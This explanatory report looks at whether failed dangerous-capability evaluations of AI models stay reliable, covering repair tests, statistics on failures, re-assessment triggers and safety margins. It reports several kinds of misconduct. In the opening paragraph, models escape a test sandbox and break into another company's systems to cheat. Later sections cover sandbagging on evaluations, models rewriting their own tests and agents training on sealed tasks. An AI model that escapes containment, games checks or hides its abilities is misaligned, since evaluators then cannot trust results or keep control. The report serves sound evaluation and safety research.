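Models can also use hacking to gain access they weren't given. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an OpenAI test of models' cyber abilities in July 2026. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of accounts or network access as a lasting barrier for a model that is good at breaking into computers. It is also a weak barrier when a user is willing to provide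 them.

### Laboratory work

The best evidence on physical skills comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants had unlimited attempts but no protocols or human guidance.

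The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The failure to find an effect is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

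Other measures point to a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered success, to 2.62.

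The models helped most with tasks that consisted of following a procedure. They often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic sequences and materials, and a novice may not be able to recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with the hands. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

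The trial measured how much a model helps an untrained person, not what the model knows or could do by directing skilled people. CSIS mentions another study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with people using only the internet. Writing a protocol and carrying it out are separate capabilities, and a model can acquire the first without laboratory practice.

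Experts still need laboratory tests to find out what works. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The model could produce designs quickly, but the researchers had to synthesize and test nearly 300 of them to find 16 that worked.

The protection this gives depends on who is using the model. CSIS compares an actor's existing resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A novice may lack nearly all the rungs, while a well-equipped laboratory may be missing only one that a model can supply. Results from novices therefore can't support an inability argument about experts.

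### Persuasion

The same comparison applies to political influence. CSIS observes that AI can generate propaganda at scale but that influence also requires an audience and access to platforms, though this is an informed judgement rather than a trial result.

A model may fail to persuade people because it argues badly in conversation or because it has no audience, and it would need different resources to fix each problem. To argue better, it needs people's reactions. An agent working alone might struggle to get them, but a popular chatbot receives them all day, and its developer can train on them. A model that argues well but has no audience needs accounts and followers, which better arguments may not provide. A test in which volunteers talk to a model and then report their opinions measures only how well the model argues.

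Feedback on persuasion is also slower and less reliable than feedback on hacking. People can say that an argument convinced them and later vote as they always have. Even if the model learns how they voted, it may not be able to tell whether its argument, a friend or the news influenced them. A model could practise on simulated people, but it might learn only what persuades the simulation.

### AI research

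AI research is a special case because a model that is good at it can use it to acquire other missing capabilities. For example, an agent that invented a more efficient way to train models could apply that method to whichever skill it lacked.

Anthropic's own figures suggest rapid progress. The company reports a speed-up of about 52 times on one task that involved improving training code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work it counted as led by Claude, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

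*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work that has no measure as simple as a speed-up. The researchers chose two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of credit for using Claude, further credit for processors, and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if for the conference. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

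The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except a fault in the scaffold, which the researchers patched. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Both started with ideas similar to the authors' own early ones, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial data sets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their Claude credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference in this case.

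An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft also warned the agents about many of the faults that the human authors later found, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents noticed the faults but didn't know what to do about them, so they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They never started over, though they had the time and tools to do so.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried to repair these failures with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. After some pilot runs, they gave it the records and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none seemed to solve the main problems. This is direct evidence against one kind of self-repair, but Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so an unrestricted version might have done better.

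In a further check, GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's own scaffold to work on one of the two questions. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar failure on a complex board game, where frontier models could write notes on what they had learned but had not improved after 30 trials.

Two research questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To let others check their interpretation, Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the records. The grades were low enough that mild bias probably wouldn't have changed either verdict, but nobody knows whether newer models would fail in the same way.

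These findings are compatible with Anthropic's figures, because an agent can make code much faster without knowing which questions are worth asking, and the people who supervise Claude at Anthropic can supply the judgement that the agents in the experiment lacked.

Closing a narrow gap may take only engineering if existing training methods can do it, so the rejected papers are most reassuring about gaps that nobody yet knows how to close. Lermen makes a related argument, without an experiment, that AI will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research (work on making models behave as people intend) because capabilities are easier to score.

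### How much weight a negative result can bear

In cybersecurity, a model's failure at one token budget is weak evidence that it would fail at a larger one. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attack on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, so a test that stops at 10 million would miss attacks that cost less than $200. A negative result would be stronger evidence if scores had stopped rising as the budget grew. It might also be stronger on ranges with active defenders, where an agent that loses its access after a mistake has fewer chances to learn.

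The trial supports a claim about hands-on biology only for novices who work alone for up to 156 hours over eight weeks with models from mid-2025, and it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit even for them. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The claim would weaken if newer models gave better advice, if users became more skilled at asking for it, or if automated laboratories did the physical steps. An accurate computer simulation of the experiments would weaken it further, because the model could practise without a laboratory.

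There is no comparable figure for persuasion. A developer who thinks a model lacks political influence because it has no audience is relying on control of the model's accounts. The developer should therefore check that control rather than the model's arguments.

For open-ended AI research, the evidence comes from agents working alone for six days with $3,000 of model credit. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, but they did not test this. A reliable automatic judge of research could make this capability easier to acquire, because developers could train models on its judgments. The AI reviewer in the experiment rejected both weak papers, but it was not tested on a good one, so it is unclear whether it is reliable or simply rejects everything.

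If models do become good at open-ended research, negative evaluation results in other domains will also become less reliable, especially where the missing work is done on a computer. Negative results for laboratory work would lose reliability more slowly, because better research methods might reduce the number of experiments a model needs but would not make cells grow faster.

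## How can an evaluator test whether a model can acquire what it lacks?

To test whether a model can acquire a capability it lacks, an evaluator can take a task the model has failed, give the model time and tools to fix whatever went wrong, and test it again on tasks it hasn't seen. Most parts of this repair test already exist in evaluators' guidelines or in research on self-improving agents, but combining them to check a negative result is still a proposal.

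### The steps of a repair test

Suppose the magazine with the crossword prize wants to know whether its model will go on failing. The staff could proceed as follows:

1. They keep a full record of the model's 50 failed attempts.
2. They give the model this record and a stated repair budget, which fixes its time, money, computing power and internet access.
3. The model works on old puzzles with published solutions. It may write programs, keep notes or train a helper, if the deployment would allow the same.
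4. With whatever it has kept, the model attempts 50 sealed puzzles, which it has had no chance to see. A puzzle counts as solved if any attempt within the budget completes it.
5. The staff start again from the original model with a larger budget, then with a larger one still.
6. At every budget they also run a control, in which the model gets the same resources but the software deletes its tools, notes and weight changes after each attempt.

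The control is there because a larger budget also allows more attempts. In the invented ten-step task, the unrepaired model had a 0.17% chance of success per attempt. If the budget allows 100 attempts, a model that retains nothing between them has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that spends nine-tenths of the budget repairing both weak steps has only ten attempts left. If the repairs work, each attempt has a 42% chance of success, and the model will almost certainly succeed at least once. If they fail, its chance over the ten attempts is only 1.6%, lower than if it had used the whole budget for attempts.

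For the crosswords, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Repair budget | Sealed puzzles solved when the model keeps its work | Sealed puzzles solved by the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 10 hours | 21 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| 100 hours | 43 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

Staff who stopped after an hour would have reported that the model couldn't repair itself. By ten hours, it had solved 21 puzzles. Extra tries account for perhaps two of those, and the rest depend on something the model kept. To find out what, the staff can delete its word-finding program and rerun the sealed puzzles, then do the same with its notes.

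| Part of the test | Existing practice | What is proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording failures | METR asks evaluators to describe why each failed run failed | Giving that record to the model |
| Practice before scoring | METR has people improve the agent on development tasks | Having the model do this work within a fixed budget |
| Sealed tasks | METR scores on separate test tasks, and Athanor used hidden tests | Little change |
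| Larger budgets | UK AISI varies the number of tokens | Varying everything in the repair budget |
| A control that keeps nothing | Some self-improvement studies remove one part of the system | Matching the control's budget to the repair run's |

The failure record may not help the agent. In an experiment with two Claude models, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues varied what agents learned about their previous attempt. Some agents learned nothing, some saw their last proposed fix, and some also saw which tests still failed. The researchers detected no difference in how many tasks the agents solved. But the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, and they estimate that a reliable answer would take seven to nine times as many tasks. Evaluators running a repair test could find out whether the record helps on their own tasks by withholding it in some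 runs.

It also helps to record how much of the budget the model used, because a hundred-hour budget is little evidence of persistence if the model stopped trying after three hours. In the same experiment, the weaker model changed nothing in 52–59% of the later rounds it ran, compared with 13–21% for the stronger one.

The model has to find the cause of its failures without the evaluator's help. If a staff member suggests using a word list, the test measures the model together with a good adviser. That may be the right test when the concern is a skilled user, but the evaluator should then report the advice as part of the repair budget.

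### Harmless stand-ins

If a model passes a test of whether it can acquire a dangerous skill, the evaluator is left with a model, or a folder of tools, that can carry out the dangerous task. One way to avoid this is to test a harmless skill that is about as hard to acquire. For a model that can't attack an unfamiliar industrial controller, evaluators could invent a controller with its own command language and ask the model to make it display a message. The task requires the same kind of learning, but the result is useless against a real factory.

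The stand-in task should be about as hard for the model to learn as the capability it represents. It should have a similar number of steps the model can't yet do, a similar amount of public material to learn from and a similar delay before the model finds out whether it succeeded. If a laboratory step takes three days, a puzzle that a program marks in a second makes the capability look far too easy to acquire. Evaluators could correct for this by allowing only 18 scored attempts, the number that fits into eight weeks at three days each.

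Nobody knows how well results on stand-in tasks transfer to the dangerous tasks they represent. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023) that most dangerous capabilities are probably so highly correlated that measuring any one of them would be enough, and that researchers could check this directly. The ability to acquire capabilities may vary more between domains. In *Skill∞*, self-revision helped greatly in mathematics but not in cybersecurity, so an evaluator who had used mathematics as the stand-in for hacking would have overestimated how much self-revision helped the model hack. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on evaluations in 2025, it listed as an open question how reliably simple measures predict complex abilities.

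Evaluators could discard bad stand-ins by trying them on models whose results on the real task they already know. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed UK AISI's Zero Energy range, while two other models solved it. If Sol learned the invented controller's language as well as those two did, that exercise would not predict results on Zero Energy. Three models are too few to show that a stand-in works, and its results might not transfer to the real task for the next model. For now, success on a stand-in is a reason to examine the real capability more closely, and failure only weakly supports an inability argument.

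### A ladder of scaffolds

A repair test shows whether a model improved, but it may not show whether the model can now do something that was previously out of its reach or just does the same things more often. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these. It keeps the model fixed and gives it four scaffolds in turn:

- no tools
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to search for and retrieve code as well
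- the ability to write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds

Every scaffold gets the same tasks, and the agent completes every round even after it has passed. This removes a weakness of the researchers' earlier data, in which work on a task stopped at the first success. After each round they would record the gain in quality and the coverage, which is the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If an agent makes five attempts at each of 40 tasks and solves 12 of them at least once, its coverage at *k* = 5 is 30%.

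Coverage stands in for the reachable set, which nobody can measure directly. The results could show several patterns:

| Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Coverage is the same with all four scaffolds | These scaffolds add no reach, and an auditor who checks only the weights misses nothing on these tasks |
| Coverage levels off with each of the first three scaffolds, at a higher level when a tool adds reach | Tools can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay the same |
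| With the fourth scaffold, coverage levels off and then rises again during a run | The model can enlarge its own reachable set |
| Gains shrink in the same way with every scaffold, as they did for human programmers | The ordinary course of editing explains the data |

The third pattern would matter most to an evaluator, because the deployed model could then become more capable than its test result indicated without any check of its weights detecting a problem. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have not run the experiment, so nobody knows which pattern would appear.

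Coverage, the share of problems a model solves in at least one attempt, may be hard to interpret. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that it kept rising as they increased the number of attempts by four orders of magnitude. An open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If coverage is still rising at the largest number of attempts researchers can afford, they can't compare the levels at which it would plateau.

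Evaluators can compare scaffolds at the same number of attempts, *k*, but a higher success rate may mean either that the model can solve new tasks or that it solves the same tasks more reliably. Suppose a model solves a task in 0.1% of attempts without tools and in 10% with them. In 20 attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is 2% without tools and 88% with them. The tools seem to have added a new ability, but with 5,000 attempts the model would have a 99% chance without them. They made an existing ability much more reliable. For most purposes that is just as dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model can solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

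Coverage also counts a task as solved even if the agent can't tell which of its attempts was right. This doesn't matter when success is obvious, as with a break-in. But a model that produces one good research paper among 250 bad ones gains little unless somebody can pick out the good one.

Splitting the last step could improve the design, because that step introduces two abilities at once, writing tools and keeping them. If one version of the scaffold deleted the tools after each round, as in the control of a repair test, researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from accumulating them.

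### What thirty failures rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs 30 independent repair attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 9.5%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who runs 30 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing only failures. Over 1,000 attempts, which a popular model's users could make in a morning, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%. The table shows what a developer can claim after different numbers of failures.

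| Failed repair attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, if the rate is at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |
| 58,400 | 0.0051% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that a deployment has less than a 5% chance of even one success, an evaluator has to run about 58 times as many attempts as the deployment will involve. If each attempt cost $168, the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy, the test for a deployment of 1,000 attempts would cost nearly $10 million. A small test can be enough for a small deployment, such as a single supervised run, if the developer accepts a weaker guarantee, but it isn't enough for a product with millions of users.

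These figures count repair attempts, not sealed tasks. Suppose each of the 30 attempts ends with 50 sealed crosswords, and the model fails them all. Whether it solves the 50 crosswords depends mostly on whether it built a working word-finder beforehand, so they give little more information than one would. The upper bound on the chance that a repair works is therefore still 9.5%, not the 0.2% that 1,500 independent failures would give. The 30 attempts may not be independent either. If a website that the model needs was down all week, all 30 failures have one cause, and the evaluator has learned about as much as from a single attempt.

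Published results often can't be used in this formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined some of the zero or near-zero scores that developers report and found that OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a Google report on Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the challenge's complexity. Treating each score as a count of independent trials would give three bounds that mean different things.

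#### Attempts that build on each other

The formula also assumes that an attempt in deployment is no more likely to succeed than one in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* shows how much the result depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent has failed all ten of its test attempts at each. A developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record is enough for a deployment with up to 169 attempts at individual milestones (a computer-assisted calculation raises the number to 185). If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record is enough for only 10 attempts.

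The reason is that saved progress makes the risk grow much faster with the number of attempts. If the agent has a small chance *p* of passing each of *k* milestones and makes *B* attempts, its chance of completing the task is roughly

*Bp*ᵏ if failures erase everything, and (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*! if it keeps its progress.

With four milestones, making ten times as many attempts raises the first chance about tenfold and the second about 10,000-fold, as long as both remain small.

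Even the bound of 10 assumes that the agent never gets better at a milestone. The agent can have a memory and change its strategy, but its chance of success after any history must not exceed its chance in the test. A model that writes itself a useful tool breaks this condition. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that a milestone test can't check the condition. An evaluator can check it with a repair test by measuring the success rate at each milestone before and after the model has worked on its failures.

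#### Getting more from fewer attempts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict rare failures without running a test as large as the deployment. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, and find that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. This let them forecast behaviour across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested. A developer could use the method for a model that stays the same, but it extrapolates over queries, so it doesn't account for what a model might learn between them.

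An evaluator also needs fewer attempts if the test better separates models that can close a gap from those that can't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of a failure depends on how differently safe and unsafe models perform. Suppose a model that can close a gap passes the repair test 90% of the time, and a model that can't close it appears to pass 10% of the time because of luck or bad scoring. A single failure then divides the odds that the model can close the gap by nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a model causes harm in 0.05% of responses rather than 0.1%.

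To use this reasoning, the evaluator has to know that capable models pass 90% of the time. METR recommends running the whole evaluation on a reference model to see whether the score is sensible. For a repair test, the evaluator could take a model that has built a certain tool before, delete the tool, and see how often the model rebuilds it. If it rarely does, the test is poor at detecting the ability to repair, and other models' failures are only weak evidence that they lack it.

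### A threshold on self-correction

Some researchers have suggested using a model's ability to fix its own mistakes to decide where a company may deploy it. They proposed this in a 2023 discussion of responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company states what capabilities it can handle safely and when it would have to stop until its protections improve. Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, claimed there that careful engineers could test a model's capabilities reliably by fine-tuning it.

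David Krueger, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment. He pointed out that new elicitation techniques appear often and unpredictably, and that a system with tools can do much more than the language model inside it. He argued that a company's privileged access to its model is unlikely to outweigh the ingenuity of the whole world.

Hubinger conceded on 23 November 2023 that his claim was probably too strong, but he thought the problem manageable. He replied that better scaffolds usually helped little compared with larger models, and that the problem mostly affected large-scale deployments. He added that a developer could test a model directly for abilities that would make scaffolds much better, such as correcting its own errors. He suggested setting a threshold on self-correction, above which a company would deploy a model only where it could test the relevant scaffold beforehand.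 METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had given a similar example two months earlier, in which a model able to replicate and adapt would require strong information security.

The proposal has an advantage over testing each dangerous skill separately. A model that can't correct itself is unlikely to overcome a failure in any domain on its own, so one result bears on many inability arguments. The threshold also takes effect before anyone knows which capability the model will acquire.

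Later evidence has weakened Hubinger's point about scaffolds. Naptime and the Darwin Gödel Machine both greatly improved the scores of frozen models on particular tasks. Scaffolds may still matter less than model size on average, but an inability argument is about particular tasks.

Error correction doesn't guarantee self-repair, so a model can pass a debugging test without being able to close a gap that needs judgement. The agents in the AI research experiment fixed almost every technical fault and understood the criticism of their papers, but they couldn't use it to improve their research. The threshold would be more informative if it used a repair test, with separate results for tool-building, learning from notes and training a helper. Hubinger did not say how to measure self-correction or how much of it would be too much.

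Today's best models, which built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, have probably passed any threshold people would have chosen in 2023. Applied strictly, the rule would stop companies from selling such models to customers who build their own scaffolds, who make up much of their business. A company could comply more cheaply by offering the model to the public only in scaffolds it had tested, such as a chat service that can't run code, and giving open-ended access only to customers who submit their scaffolds for testing.

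If the model rewrites its scaffold after being tested, the test covers only the starting version unless the company takes one of two precautions. It could reset all files to the tested version every night, which limits the repair budget to one day, and a repair test can match that. Or it could let changes accumulate and test the model with a repair budget as large as the one it will have in deployment.

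Hubinger thought the problem would be much smaller if a company kept its largest model mostly in-house for alignment research. This does limit the number of people inventing new scaffolds, but internal deployment can be riskier for self-repair, because a model that does research inside an AI company may have more computing power, better data and easier access to its own weights than any customer could provide.

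### What can go wrong

#### Leaks and faulty scoring

A model with internet access may find the sealed tasks or train on them, as some agents did in PostTrainBench. Signs of this include long quotations from a known solution, or a finished program written in one attempt where METR would expect trial and error. Open Philanthropy recommends keeping a private set of tasks and measuring how much lower models score on it than on the published set.

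A leak makes a model look better at repair than it is, and a faulty scorer can make it look worse by rejecting correct fixes. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their scorer on 50 fixes known to be correct, its faults made it reject 23, so a model that had repaired itself would have seemed to fail almost half the time. Evaluators should therefore test the scorer on some correct answers before they score the model. They also have to keep the scorer where the model can't edit it, because a model that can rewrite its own tests may make them easier instead of improving.

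#### Budgets that are too small

If the repair budget is too small, a model that can learn will score zero, just like one that can't. The budget should be at least as large as the one the model would have in deployment, which may be impossible when the deployment lasts for months. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has found no limit and should report that. Scores that stay flat as the budget grows are more reassuring, unless the evaluator tested only small budgets. In the invented crossword results, the model had solved nothing after an hour because it was still writing its program.

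#### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also hide its ability to learn. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, list several conditions for the usual remedy, fine-tuning the model on examples of the best possible performance, to work:

- The examples must come from something at least as capable as the model. If they come from a model that is itself underperforming, they teach underperformance.
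- The examples must suit the model. If they show physics problems solved by algebra, a model that was better at running simulations may get worse.
- The test must resemble the training. In a task with many steps, each action changes what the model sees next, so it soon reaches situations that the examples didn't cover.

The last condition is especially hard to meet in a repair test, where the model may work for days and choose its own route. It is still unknown whether a capable model could exploit the difference. Balesni and colleagues also suggest comparing a series of models that differ only in size or computing power. If larger models usually do better and the largest suddenly does worse, the evaluator has reason to investigate.

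More attempts don't help much if a model has recognised the test and decided to underperform, because, as Kaur points out, all its answers follow from that one decision. Evaluators then learn little more from a thousand failures than from ten. METR suggests checking an evaluation on a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A version for repair tests would hide its ability to improve, for instance by ignoring its own notes. If the evaluators couldn't tell it from a model that really doesn't learn, they would know that a model can hide this ability from their test.

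#### A test that creates the capability

A repair test can produce the dangerous capability it is meant to detect. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing a safer stand-in skill, but sometimes they need to test the real one. They then have to treat the model's tools, notes and trained helpers as dangerous material, keep them off shared systems and delete them afterwards. Fine-tuning a model to stop it underperforming adds to the risk, because it can teach the model the skill.

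The evaluators' help can also distort the result. If they supply a carefully prepared data set that no user could obtain, a success doesn't show that the model would acquire the skill in deployment. Evaluators can avoid this by limiting the model to materials that it or a user could get.

#### Agents that leave the test environment

A repair test encourages a model to look for missing resources, so the model has more reason to leave its test environment than it would in an ordinary test. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during a hacking test in July 2026. A repair test of hacking skills would give such models a long time to work and an instruction to find whatever they lacked.

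Cutting off the network makes the test safer but also stops the model from acquiring capabilities by downloading an open model, renting a processor or asking another system for help. A failure in the test therefore doesn't show that the model would fail in a deployment where it could do these things. Evaluators can restore part of this access with local copies of websites and open models, and with simulated payment and cloud services like those UK AISI used in RepliBench. If evaluators can't safely copy or simulate a route, they have to leave it out of the test, and the developer has to block it in the deployment before relying on the result.

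## How long can a negative result be relied on, and what can replace it?

Developers who keep relying on a negative result need to know when to test again, so they use re-assessment triggers, which are events or dates that require them to repeat the evaluation. They may also keep a safety margin between the measured capability and the danger threshold to allow for later gains.

### When developers have to test again

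Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, analysing the dangers its models pose and its protections against them. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

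Scheduled reports can be slow to cover new capabilities. Suppose an agent builds itself a set of new tools on 2 January, the day after the date a Risk Report covers. Anthropic may publish that report up to 30 days later and the next one six months after that. Nearly seven months could pass before a scheduled report covers the agent with its new tools, unless someone at the company decides in the meantime that the model poses significantly greater risks.

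Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that, under their frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI schedule re-assessment around training and so miss scaffold changes. Their description of Anthropic's triggers fits an older policy better than the present one. The 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Neither trigger is in the July 2026 version.

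Their practical conclusion still holds for Anthropic, because none of its present triggers mentions a change to the scaffold, tools or memory. The closest provision requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This requirement depends on what the model is doing, not on when its training ended.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a partial exception because it covers agentic systems as well as newly trained models, so a powerful new agent built around an old model could need its own assessment. That helps when the company builds the agent and launches it on a particular day, but it helps less when an agent adds a few tools to itself every week, because there is no obvious moment to ask whether it has become a new system. The rule may also change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face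 breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, with safety research exempt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period gives evaluators time to work before a model starts improving anything, but two weeks is short compared with the 11 weeks METR took to investigate how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The waiting period also starts when a model is trained, so it would not apply to an old model that had acquired a much better scaffold.

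### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A developer's estimate of when to test again depends on how fast capabilities are improving, and AI itself may be speeding up that improvement. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could make all the other dangers in its policy develop very quickly. It therefore has a threshold for automated research, which can be met in two ways.

A set of models would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. A "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress would also meet it. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double both the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research and the rate it would expect without that contribution. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part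 of the increase.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and training efficiency each used to improve threefold in a year, the combined gain was ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Having twice as many productive researchers might not achieve this, since doubling the work does not necessarily double the rate.

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition so that the threshold is not met if progress is steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, however much AI contributes. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found hard to define.

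The acceleration has been just as hard to measure. Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the report with access to unpublished data and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

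In its wider study, METR estimated that benchmark scores since October 2025 were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The threshold of two lies inside that interval, so a company with these data could be comfortably below it or well past it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, took the second view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Outsiders cannot easily check either view because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

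On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected pace.

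Basing decisions on forecasts makes sense when measurements arrive late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is already over. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had once identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A developer that schedules its next test by last year's rate of progress can make the same mistake.

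### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose a developer decides that an agent becomes dangerous when it can carry out cyberattacks that would take an expert eight hours. In testing, the agent manages attacks that would take an expert two hours, so the margin is fourfold. Suppose also that the length of attack the agent can manage doubles every four months as engineers and users improve the set-up. After two doublings, or eight months, the margin is gone.

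Now let the agent repair itself once, just after the test. Write *m* for the margin, *r* for the factor by which self-repair raises its capability and *d* for the doubling time. The time left is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*m*/*r*)

If the agent writes a tool that lets it carry out attacks 1.5 times as long, the remaining gap is about 2.7-fold (4/1.5), which the agent closes in about 5.7 months. A fourfold gain would close the gap immediately.

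The last column of the table shows what happens if the trend also speeds up by METR's factor of 1.9, which shortens the doubling time from four months to about 2.1. (All the other numbers are invented.)

| Gain from self-repair | Time left if capability doubles every 4 months | Time left if it doubles every 2.1 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 months | 3.0 months |
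| 2 times | 4.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 3 times | 1.7 months | 0.9 months |
| 4 times | None | None |

The developer has to start testing again before the time is up, because testing itself takes time. If a new assessment takes 11 weeks, as METR's did, a developer with 5.7 months has to begin it about three months after the last one. A developer with only three months has to begin within about two weeks.

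Raising the margin from fourfold to eightfold keeps a negative result reliable for only one more doubling, or four months in this example. It also requires the developer to treat a model as dangerous once it can manage attacks of only one hour, which rules out many useful products.

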